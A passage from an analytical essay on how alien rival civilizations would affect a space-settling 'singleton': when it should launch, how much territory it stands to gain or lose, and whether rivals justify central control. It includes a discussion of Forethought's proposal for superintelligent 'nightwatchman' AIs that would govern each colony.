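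| 90% of light speed | 6% | 4.7% |
| 99% of light speed | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The newcomer gets the most space if the practical speed limit is about 75 per cent of light speed. Above that, the rival's larger head start outweighs the newcomer's ability to travel farther. The table assumes that both sides travel at the same speed, so this is not a reason for the newcomer to slow down. If the rival moves at 90 per cent of light speed, the newcomer gets about 150 million light-years in the rival's direction by matching that speed, but only about 136 million by travelling at 75 per cent.

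The rival's distance has little effect on the newcomer's final territory. Olson finds that, over a wide range of speeds, this territory differs by less than a factor of two between a rival just outside our supercluster and one eight billion light-years away. A more distant rival has more space between it and the newcomer, but its light takes longer to arrive, so it has been expanding for longer by the time the newcomer sees it.

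Two visible rivals could trap the newcomer, so that it would meet one of them in every direction before cosmic expansion stopped it. If both are three billion light-years away and 90 degrees apart in the sky, they trap it when everyone expands at more than about 76 per cent of light speed. If they are on opposite sides of the sky, 29 per cent is enough. As speeds rise above these thresholds, the newcomer's territory shrinks rapidly.

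Olson calls these best-case results for the newcomer. They assume that it sees each rival at the start of its expansion and that there are no others it can't yet see. He also notes that astronomers are least likely to see the most damaging rivals, those whose frontiers move very fast.

The same reasoning limits how large a head start an unseen rival could have. If a rival's expansion would be visible but its light hasn't reached us, the rival must have been expanding for less time than that light takes to arrive. At 90 per cent of light speed, its frontier could still have covered almost nine-tenths of the distance to us. Each year of delay could then reduce the singleton's reach by a share up to ten times as large as if the rival were starting now.

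A singleton could not solve this problem by waiting for evidence of rivals. If a rival a billion light-years away started today, and both expanded at 90 per cent of light speed, a singleton that launched as soon as it saw the rival would get 50 million light-years in that direction, instead of the 500 million it would get by launching today. Some rivals might not be visible at all until contact. Ord describes how a civilization could achieve this by postponing all visible activity in each galaxy until light from that activity could no longer escape the region the civilization would eventually settle. The delay might waste few of its resources, since stars will radiate away less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light.

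### How far to aim

Rivals also affect which galaxies a singleton should try to reach. Sandberg argues that it should concentrate on those about λ^(−1/3) away, where λ is the density of civilizations. There is little space to gain much closer than that, since half the volume of a sphere lies in the outer fifth of its radius, and other civilizations will probably have reached much more distant galaxies first.

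Sandberg introduces λ as the rate at which civilizations appear per volume of space and time, but the cube root makes sense only if λ is the number of civilizations per volume of space. With one civilization per million galaxies, as in the grabby aliens model, the formula gives about 800 million light-years. The nearest rival would be about 440 million light-years away on average, and a sphere with the volume of an average territory would have a radius of about 500 million light-years. Ships aimed at galaxies several billion light-years away would therefore almost certainly arrive too late.

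A singleton that doesn't know the density of rival civilizations has to divide its effort across distances. If it gives equal probability to every order of magnitude of that density, it should give equal priority to each doubling of distance. For example, the range from 100 to 200 million light-years would get as much priority as the range from one to two billion.

According to Sandberg, a singleton can stop worrying about others arriving first if civilizations are rare enough. He puts the threshold at

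λ < (4π/3)/*D*³,

where *D* is the radius of the reachable universe. The constant seems to be upside down. A sphere of that radius has a volume of (4π/3)*D*³, so the expected number of civilizations inside it is less than one when

λ < 3/(4π*D*³).

The printed threshold is about 17.5 times the corrected one, which is about one civilization per 15,300 cubic billion light-years, using Sandberg's radius. At the printed threshold, there would be 17 or 18 civilizations within reach on average, so rivals would still be a concern.

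Even meeting the corrected threshold would not make a singleton safe from competition. If civilizations arise at random and the expected number is one, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, civilizations would have to be about 20 times rarer, even without counting those that expand into the reachable universe from outside.

### Delay losses from rivals and from cosmic expansion

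The expansion of the universe is a reason to hurry even if nobody else exists. But Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, rejects a "grand strategy of haste". Only about one part in five billion of the total galaxies moves out of reach each year. In his paper on the edges of the universe, Ord calculates that losing 1 per cent would take 50 million years. The proportions are nearly the same for any travel speed above about 2 per cent of light speed.

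The table compares these losses with the losses to rivals one billion light-years away on every side, assuming everyone expands at half the speed of light and the rivals start now. The first row uses Ord's yearly rate, and the last column follows from the border formula.

| Launch delay | Territory lost to cosmic expansion, no rivals | Territory lost to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 0.0015% |
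| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.15% |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 100 million years | 2% | 14% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 88% |

With rivals at this distance, a short delay makes the singleton lose about 7.5 times as large a share of what it could otherwise get as it would with no rivals. The difference shrinks if rivals are farther away, and at about 7.5 billion light-years the two shares would be roughly equal.

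Counted in galaxies, however, a singleton loses much less to delay if it has rivals. At half the speed of light, a singleton with no rivals could reach about 2.5 billion galaxies by Ord's count, and would lose half a galaxy for each year of delay. With rivals a billion light-years away, it could reach only about 470,000, and would lose one for about every 1,400 years of delay. (Hanson and colleagues, who include smaller galaxies, would count about a million in the same space.) Rivals take most of the galaxies whatever the singleton does, so fewer depend on when it launches.

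This weakens Aaronson's argument for anyone who is unsure whether rivals exist. Someone who values every galaxy equally should choose a launch date mainly for the case in which humanity is alone, because most of the galaxies at stake are in that case. Even if these rivals are 99 per cent likely to exist, a year's delay reduces the expected number of galaxies by only about 2.2 parts in ten billion, compared with two parts in ten billion if they certainly don't exist.

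The proportional loss in the universe with rivals would matter more to someone who would be nearly satisfied with a few thousand galaxies, or who gives crowded universes extra weight because they contain more copies of the person choosing. But that loss is small too, so their reason to hurry would still be weak.

These comparisons assume that dark energy has a constant density. Ord describes two alternatives. If the density grows with time, the expansion of space could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, so civilizations might have much less time. If the acceleration of that expansion is temporary or only apparent, there may be no limit to how many galaxies a civilization could reach. A singleton would then lose no galaxies to cosmic expansion by waiting. In a large enough universe, though, it would certainly meet other civilizations on every side, however rarely they arise, so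 rivals would be the main reason to start early.

### What a safer launch is worth

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* cites an estimate that each century of delay in settling our supercluster loses at least 10^46 potential human lives. Yet Bostrom concludes that someone who wants to maximize the total number of lives should put safety ahead of speed, because a catastrophe that prevents settlement would lose all of them, while a delay would lose only a small part.

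Rivals increase the cost of delay, so they could in principle reverse this conclusion. To check, let *q* be the chance that an immediate launch ends in irreversible disaster and *r* the chance after a delay. If the delay costs a fraction *L* of the territory, waiting is better when

(1 − *r*)(1 − *L*) > 1 − *q*.

For small losses, this means the delay must reduce the risk by at least about (1 − *q*)*L*, which is never much more than *L*.

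For a 10,000-year delay, the losses in the table add up to about 0.0017 per cent. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the risk of disaster by about 1 in 60,000. If an immediate launch had a 1 per cent chance of disaster, lowering that chance to 0.9983 per cent would justify the delay.

Closer or faster rivals don't change this much. If both they and the singleton expand at 90 per cent of light speed, the required reduction in risk is about 1 in 34,000. If the frontiers would meet in only 19 million years, it is about 1 in 1,300. A delay of 10,000 years that lowered the risk by one percentage point would still be worthwhile unless the frontiers would meet in less than about 1.5 million years. The required reduction could be smaller still if rivals would make good use of the galaxies the singleton lost to them.

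Ten thousand years is longer than recorded history and would leave plenty of time to test replicators and correct founding rules. Mistakes would be much harder to correct after a launch. If people on Earth discovered an error 1,000 years after launching ships at half the speed of light, a radio message could catch the ships 1,000 light-years from Earth. At 90 per cent of light speed, it would catch them 9,000 light-years away, and at 99 per cent, 99,000 light-years away. The ships would also have to receive and accept the correction. Finding errors before launch matters more for faster ships.

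The calculation assumes that waiting is safe. If a singleton confined to the Solar System had a one-in-a-million chance of being destroyed each year, a 10,000-year delay would carry about a 1 per cent chance of destruction. That expected loss is about 600 times the loss from rivals and cosmic expansion together. Dangers within the Solar System are therefore much more likely than rivals a billion light-years away to be a reason to leave soon.

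A singleton could reduce many of those dangers by building independent settlements around the Sun and a few nearby stars while it kept testing the probes meant for other galaxies. This would give it most of the safety of an early start while giving up almost no territory. But a settlement able to survive on its own could probably build launchers too, and its inhabitants might decide to launch probes before the testing was finished.

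## Whether rivals are a reason for tighter central control

A singleton would have to control every launcher its settlers could build to stop them from launching untested probes. It might want that power even without alien rivals, to protect its colonies from one another. Rivals would add other reasons for central control. Hiding from them would require strict control, and colonies that faced another civilization separately might defend themselves badly, make contradictory promises, or start a war that drew in the rest. But a strong central authority that slowed or forbade expansion could leave its civilization weaker against rivals.

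### Defence and bargaining

Forethought lists defence against aliens among the public goods that a scattered civilization may find hard to fund. A public good benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, so each colony would rather leave the cost to others. Colonies far from the border have the least reason to pay. In a territory of a million galaxies, about 6 per cent would be on the surface. If defence took 1 per cent of the territory's resources and only the surface galaxies paid for it, they would have to spend about 17 per cent of theirs. Forethought suggests that compulsory taxes may be the best way to share such costs.

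Distance makes a defence tax much less useful than it would be on Earth. Supplies from the centre of the singleton's territory would take hundreds of millions of years to arrive, so the centre would have to send them long before anyone knew whether the border needed them. If war strongly favours the defender, the border galaxies could probably manage without them. Knowledge is much easier to share. A design for a better sensor can be sent at the speed of light and copied with almost no resources, and colonies that trusted one another would have little reason to keep it secret.

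A common authority would help more with bargaining. Suppose a rival offers to stop at an agreed border. If a thousand frontier colonies each decide for themselves, the rival needs a promise from every colony that can launch ships. A colony that refuses could take galaxies beyond the border and give the rival a reason to start expanding again. The rival could also offer the colonies different terms and turn them against one another. A singleton could prevent this without a central negotiator by giving every colony the same rules about which agreements it may make.

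### The race at the frontier

The most detailed argument for control is about a race among a civilization's own colonists. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models colonists who send "seeds" to "oases", such as stars, where they gather resources and launch more seeds. Whoever reaches an oasis first gets it, and nobody can enforce any other claim. The colonists want different things, and each colony makes its own decisions.

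In a simplified form of his equation, the number of new colonies that each colony can expect to found is

*G* = *R*(*T* − *x*/*v*) / (*C* × *A*(*x*)).

Here *T* is the time from one generation of colonies to the next, *x* is the distance between them and *v* is the speed of the seeds, so a colony grows for *T* − *x*/*v* before it launches its own seeds. *R* is the amount of resources it has by then, *C* is the amount needed to make one seed, and *A*(*x*) is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip.

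Suppose *G* is ten at the front of the wave. A colony there could launch earlier or aim farther and still expect to found at least one new colony. Its descendants would pull ahead and claim the next oases first. Other colonies would fall behind unless they did the same, and this competition would continue until *G* fell to one. The frontier would then move at the highest speed colonists could sustain, with each colony using everything it had to produce a single successor. Any colony that used resources for something else would fall behind, whatever the first settlers had wanted.

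Colonies would spend much of this on making seeds tougher. If seeds face a constant risk per light-year and a colony needs to launch a trillion for one to survive, halving the risk reduces the number to a million, and halving it again reduces it to a thousand.

Despite the paper's title, Hanson's model doesn't predict that colonists would burn everything. Those who fall behind hurry to catch up and don't stay for slow projects, so the frontier could leave behind large regions with few inhabitants and plenty of unused resources that later settlers could still use.

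The waste would be worse if probes never stopped. They could gather matter and copy themselves in flight, but they would have to accelerate the matter to their own speed before using it. Accelerating one tonne to 90 per cent of light speed takes at least the energy released by converting 1.3 tonnes of matter completely into energy. At 99 per cent it takes about 6 tonnes, and at 99.9 per cent about 21. The probes would also have to throw other matter backwards, so much of what they didn't take would become fast-moving debris that anyone who came later would find hard to use.

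This argument assumes that anything physics allows will eventually be practical, and nobody has shown how a probe could collect matter at such speeds without being slowed down or destroyed. Sandberg found that reaching near-maximal speed need not use much of the total resources, which suggests that most of the waste is avoidable. But colonists in an uncontrolled race might keep using more resources for smaller and smaller gains.

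If there are rivals, racing among colonists also has an advantage, because it makes the whole civilization expand faster. If racing made the frontier 1 per cent faster than a coordinated one, and rivals on every side expanded at the coordinated speed, the civilization would gain about 1.5 per cent more territory. Racing would be worthwhile only if it used up less than about 1.5 per cent of the resources in the civilization's total territory. A singleton could do better by ordering its colonists to travel at the higher speed and assigning each galaxy to one group in advance, so that they had no reason to race one another.

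Hanson, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), argues that this kind of coordination must begin before the colonists have spread out. While technology at home is still improving, a government can send faster and better-equipped ships after anyone who leaves without permission. Once technology stops improving, later ships can no longer catch up, and the government's threats and rewards stop working. Hanson gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants. He assumes that these descendants have seen no sign of nearby aliens, so the race he describes can start without alien rivals.

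### The temptation to forbid expansion

Hanson's blog post *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, which draws on his work on grabby aliens, argues that a government strong enough to control expansion may prefer to ban it. He thinks a strong world government is likely within a few centuries, and that it would manage economic competition, population growth and changes in people's values. Independent colonies could undo this control, because their populations could grow rapidly, their values could drift, and their industries could outcompete those at home. They would also lower the status of the people running the central government.

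The government could try to control its colonies tightly, but distant colonists would wait years for every decision, and including them as equals would slow decisions for everyone. A single group that escaped and kept expanding could also undo the government's success in controlling all the others, and more colonies would make such an escape more likely. A ban on settling beyond a manageable distance would therefore look simpler and safer.

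Hanson adds that a civilization with such a ban would be at a great disadvantage if it ever met a grabby one. But he thinks a danger perhaps a billion years away "may just not carry much weight" against more immediate concerns. Officials could also point out that nobody has proved grabby aliens exist.

This is plausible as a prediction of how governments would behave. A government that cared 0.1 per cent less about each year than about the year before would give a loss 10,000 years from now about 1/22,000 of the weight of the same loss today, and a loss a billion years from now practically none. Astronomers might also never find evidence that changes officials' minds, because they are unlikely to see a fast rival until shortly before it arrives.

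Whether officials should ignore rivals depends on how long the ban lasts. If rivals are a billion light-years away, the singleton would lose almost no territory to a ban of 10,000 years, but most of its potential territory to a ban of a billion years. Most of that loss would therefore happen long before anyone met a rival, but it would take millions of years to become serious. A government could safely give rivals very little thought for now, as long as its successors could end the ban.

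Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space governance and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. A ban with an expiry date would follow both recommendations. However, the officials who decide whether to renew it might be people whose status depends on keeping it.

A permanent ban would probably fail anyway. If the chance that someone escapes and starts expanding is one in a million per year, the ban will last a million years on average and almost certainly won't last a billion. Even at one in a billion per year, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. People who had evaded the government would then most likely settle space without any of its rules. They might start early enough to lose little territory to rivals, but the singleton would have lost control of them. This is a stronger objection to a ban than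 the disadvantage against grabby aliens, because it applies even if humanity is alone.

### Whether competition would change a singleton's values

A singleton that expanded might worry that its rivals cared only about expansion, and that it would have to become like them to keep up. Competition can favour expansionist values between civilizations as well as within one, but the effect is usually much stronger within one, because its colonists start from the same place.

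Suppose two groups leave the Sun on the same day for the same galaxies, one at half the speed of light and the other 1 per cent slower. The faster group reaches every galaxy first, so the slower one gets nothing. But if two civilizations start far apart and expand towards each other, each keeps what it reaches before they meet. The table shows how much territory a singleton would lose by being slower than rivals that surrounded it at equal distances.

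| Speed of the singleton's frontier | Territory lost compared with matching the rivals' speed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% slower | 0.15% |
| 1% slower | 1.5% |
| 10% slower | 15% |
| 50% slower | 70% |

A singleton that fixed its colonists' values before they left would remove most of the competition within its own civilization. It could then keep any value that slowed its expansion only slightly, as long as its neighbours couldn't conquer it.

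Caring about good lives may hardly slow a civilization. It could send out the same probes as a civilization that wanted only to spread, and start using galaxies for its own purposes once there was nothing left to claim. The probes would already carry a lot of information about navigation and manufacturing, so instructions for what to do afterwards would add very little. If these instructions slowed the civilization by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after expanding for 10 billion light-years. The expansion of the universe would put the remaining galaxies out of reach long before this difference mattered.

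Such a civilization would need the patience to wait billions of years for most of what it wanted. Machines could probably manage this better than people, because they can compare redundant copies of their instructions and correct errors. The argument fails, though, if a civilization's values forbid something that rapid expansion requires. Suppose the fastest way to run a frontier involved creating minds that suffered. A singleton could refuse and lose little territory if another method was 1 per cent slower, but it would lose most of its territory if the alternative was half as fast.

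Assadi writes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that Carl Shulman made the first argument of this kind that he knows of, in 2012. Assadi himself discusses what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He uses farming as a historical example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land, so they won most of the conflicts over territory and their way of life spread.

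Assadi finds three things that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence. If any one of them would be enough, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are missing. For example, suppose the chance of having no world government is 50 per cent, the chance of no strong cooperation if there is no world government is 60 per cent, and the chance of no defensive advantage if there is neither is 40 per cent. The chance that all three are missing is then 12 per cent.

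Assadi mentions in a footnote that the problem returns every time civilizations from different planets meet, but he doesn't pursue it. A government of Earth's descendants wouldn't govern the aliens, so only cooperation and defence could help. With the same made-up numbers, there is a 24 per cent chance that both are missing. Tighter control at home wouldn't directly change the chance of cooperation or of defence, though it may make cooperation easier if it makes the singleton's promises more reliable.

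Defence is the more dependable protection because it requires nothing from the other side. Assadi's example is the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, who kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. A singleton whose galaxies were that hard to take could keep its values even if its neighbours had far more space.

Assadi also warns that a world government could become a lasting tyranny, or stagnate because it had no competitors. Alien rivals would come too late to prevent this. A singleton could decline for hundreds of millions of years before it met any, whereas a badly run country on Earth can fall behind its neighbours within decades.

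### The nightwatchman proposal

If colonies are too far away to govern from Earth, each could carry its own enforcer. In July 2026, the nonprofit AI Futures Project published a scenario called AI 2040. One of its supplements, mentioned in *Introducing Plan A*, deals with the government of space. It suggests that every probe sent to settle another star system might have to carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) that would stop the colony from seizing resources that belonged to others.

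Much of the debate about the supplement concerns who should own those resources. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scheme in which people receive 10 per cent of the resources now, 10 per cent in a century and 10 per cent in a millennium. People can sell their claims in the scenario's epilogue, and the post objects that this could leave most people permanently poorer than a few owners of many galaxies. It suggests making some claims impossible to sell.

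Rivals would create a more basic problem for any scheme that gave people particular galaxies. If fast rivals were a billion light-years away, they would reach nearly all of the claimed galaxies first. Giving people shares in whatever their civilization eventually settled would avoid this. The resources could also be released in stages, since a delay of a thousand years would let rivals take almost nothing extra.

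In August 2026, Forethought developed the nightwatchman into a broader proposal. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its citizens. Forethought's version would also forbid anyone from destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Within these limits, colonists could govern themselves however they liked.

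A nightwatchman would need enough power to defeat anyone else in its colony. To keep this advantage, it would monitor industrial growth and prevent people from building other superintelligences that could interfere with it. It would let probes leave only if they carried a copy of the nightwatchman and followed rules against wasteful racing. People in different star systems could ask their nightwatchmen to enforce contracts between them. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, or someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe, the nightwatchmen would receive an update.

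The proposal would remove a central assumption of Hanson's 1998 model, that nobody could enforce property rights in empty systems. Hanson assumed this because he saw no way to police probes travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. A nightwatchman would check each probe's destination before launch, when the probe is still easy to stop. This could end the race among the singleton's own colonists, but the race against rivals would continue because the rivals wouldn't have nightwatchmen.

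### Lock-in, shared flaws and surveillance

Forethought's first concern is that the proposal could lock in a bad set of rules. The rules could prevent moral and social progress if they are too broad and too hard to change, but people will find ways around them if they are too narrow, or alter them for their own purposes if they are too easy to change. Forethought therefore wants people to think carefully before settling on a final version, which may delay the first launches.

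A flaw shared by every nightwatchman could also put all the colonies in danger. Using several designs would make this less likely, but would raise the chance that at least one design is flawed. Suppose each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. With one design, there is a 1 per cent chance that every colony is affected. With ten, there is almost no chance that every colony is affected, but a 9.6 per cent chance that at least one design is flawed. Ten designs are therefore better if a flaw would harm only the colonies using that design, but one is better if any flawed nightwatchman could let someone trigger vacuum decay and destroy everything.

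Rivals strengthen the case for using several nightwatchman designs. A hidden flaw might never matter if nobody was looking for it, but a hostile civilization that captured a probe could study its nightwatchman for thousands of years. If it found a flaw, it could use the same attack against every colony with that design.

The surveillance would also have to be extensive, possibly covering every large industrial facility in every star system. Forethought accepts that some people would find life under it less valuable because they care about privacy or self-determination. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. Nobody can provide such guarantees today, but Forethought hopes that formal verification, which mathematically proves that software does what it should, may eventually make them possible.

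The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star system and the expansion of space had carried the galaxies out of contact. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to others, and Forethought thinks most lives might be lived after this point. But nothing would then prevent suffering within a galaxy. A singleton with rivals would also have to wait until those rivals were out of contact. Otherwise, its colonies would lose their protection against one another's recklessness while they still had enemies.

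### What the nightwatchmen would cost in speed

A nightwatchman would probably not slow a probe much. The probe already needs a capable computer, and the nightwatchman could build whatever else it needed from local material after landing. Even if nightwatchmen doubled the mass of every probe in Armstrong and Sandberg's design, launching all the probes would take 12 hours of the solar collectors' output instead of six.

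The time needed to secure each colony could matter more. Suppose each nightwatchman takes 1,000 years to do this before it lets new probes leave. If the frontier moves from galaxy to galaxy in steps of a million light-years at 90 per cent of light speed, each step takes about 1.1 million years. The pause would slow the frontier by only 0.09 per cent, and would reduce the singleton's territory by about 0.13 per cent if otherwise equally fast rivals were on every side.

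If the frontier moved from star to star in steps of 10 light-years, each flight would take only 11 years, and the same pause at each star would slow the frontier to about 1 per cent of light speed. The singleton should therefore send probes directly to other galaxies and let the nightwatchmen take their time with the stars in each one. Rivals that skipped the pauses would then gain very little.

A speed limit would stop colonists from wasting resources racing one another, but it would also give territory to alien rivals. A better rule would limit how many probes colonists could send to the same galaxy and let each probe travel as fast as was worthwhile.

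### Rules for meeting aliens

Forethought discusses aliens only as a possible threat to defend against, and its code leaves open whether they can own property. A colony could therefore attack a neighbouring civilization or seize its planets without breaking the code, and the rest of the singleton might face a war it had no chance to prevent. Forethought's main reason for the other prohibitions is that one colony could harm all the rest, and the same reason applies here.

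A rule against attacking aliens could also make the singleton's promises more believable, if the singleton let a rival inspect how the rule worked. The rule would protect younger civilizations that were less able to defend themselves. But someone would have to decide what counts as already occupied. If a planet has animals but no technology, settlers who take it may prevent a civilization from ever arising there.

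Very strict rules could be dangerous. If nightwatchmen could never fire first, a rival that knew this could place weapons beside every habitat in a border galaxy and attack only when all the weapons were ready. If nightwatchmen could fire whenever they felt threatened, both sides would again be in the Hobbesian trap. A more workable code might forbid unprovoked attacks and the seizure of occupied systems, but let each nightwatchman judge what counts as provocation, because an answer from Earth might take a billion years.

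Weapons are another difficulty, because a projectile that can destroy an alien habitat can also destroy a human one. A nightwatchman would therefore probably have to control the colony's weapons itself. This is consistent with Nozick's minimal state, which also has an army, but control of the weapons would make a flawed or captured nightwatchman much more dangerous.

A code of this kind would not bind the rival. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", machines that two adversaries would build together to enforce an agreement. Each side would need to be sure that the other hadn't hidden anything in the design. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote nuclear inspection software that looked honest but was designed to cheat. The winning program could confirm that an object was a nuclear weapon when it held only a very small amount of fissile material. Civilizations far more advanced than ours would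 be better at finding such tricks, but also at hiding them.

### Which powers rivals make more valuable

Rivals give a singleton the most reason to centralize decisions in which one colony's mistake could harm every colony, most clearly whether to attack another civilization and whether to keep a border agreement. The singleton could make both decisions before launch and write them into each probe's code, so it wouldn't need a central government afterwards.

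Organizing supplies from the interior to the border is worthwhile only if a well-supplied attacker could take territory. If defence is strong, a large defence tax would mainly lead to the wasted military spending that Hanson fears.

Rivals don't increase the harm per galaxy from an internal race. They leave the singleton with fewer galaxies to waste, so the total harm is smaller. Assigning galaxies in advance is still useful, but mostly for the same reasons as in an empty universe.

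The case for the most intrusive surveillance is weaker if there are rivals. Forethought wants almost perfect monitoring mainly to prevent disasters such as vacuum decay. Perfect monitoring could remove the whole risk if humanity is alone, but it would remove only a small part if several other civilizations within range might also cause such a disaster. The colonists would give up just as much privacy in either case.

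Rivals are no reason to manage the colonies' population, trade or culture from Earth, and settlers who face rivals lose more by waiting for central approval.
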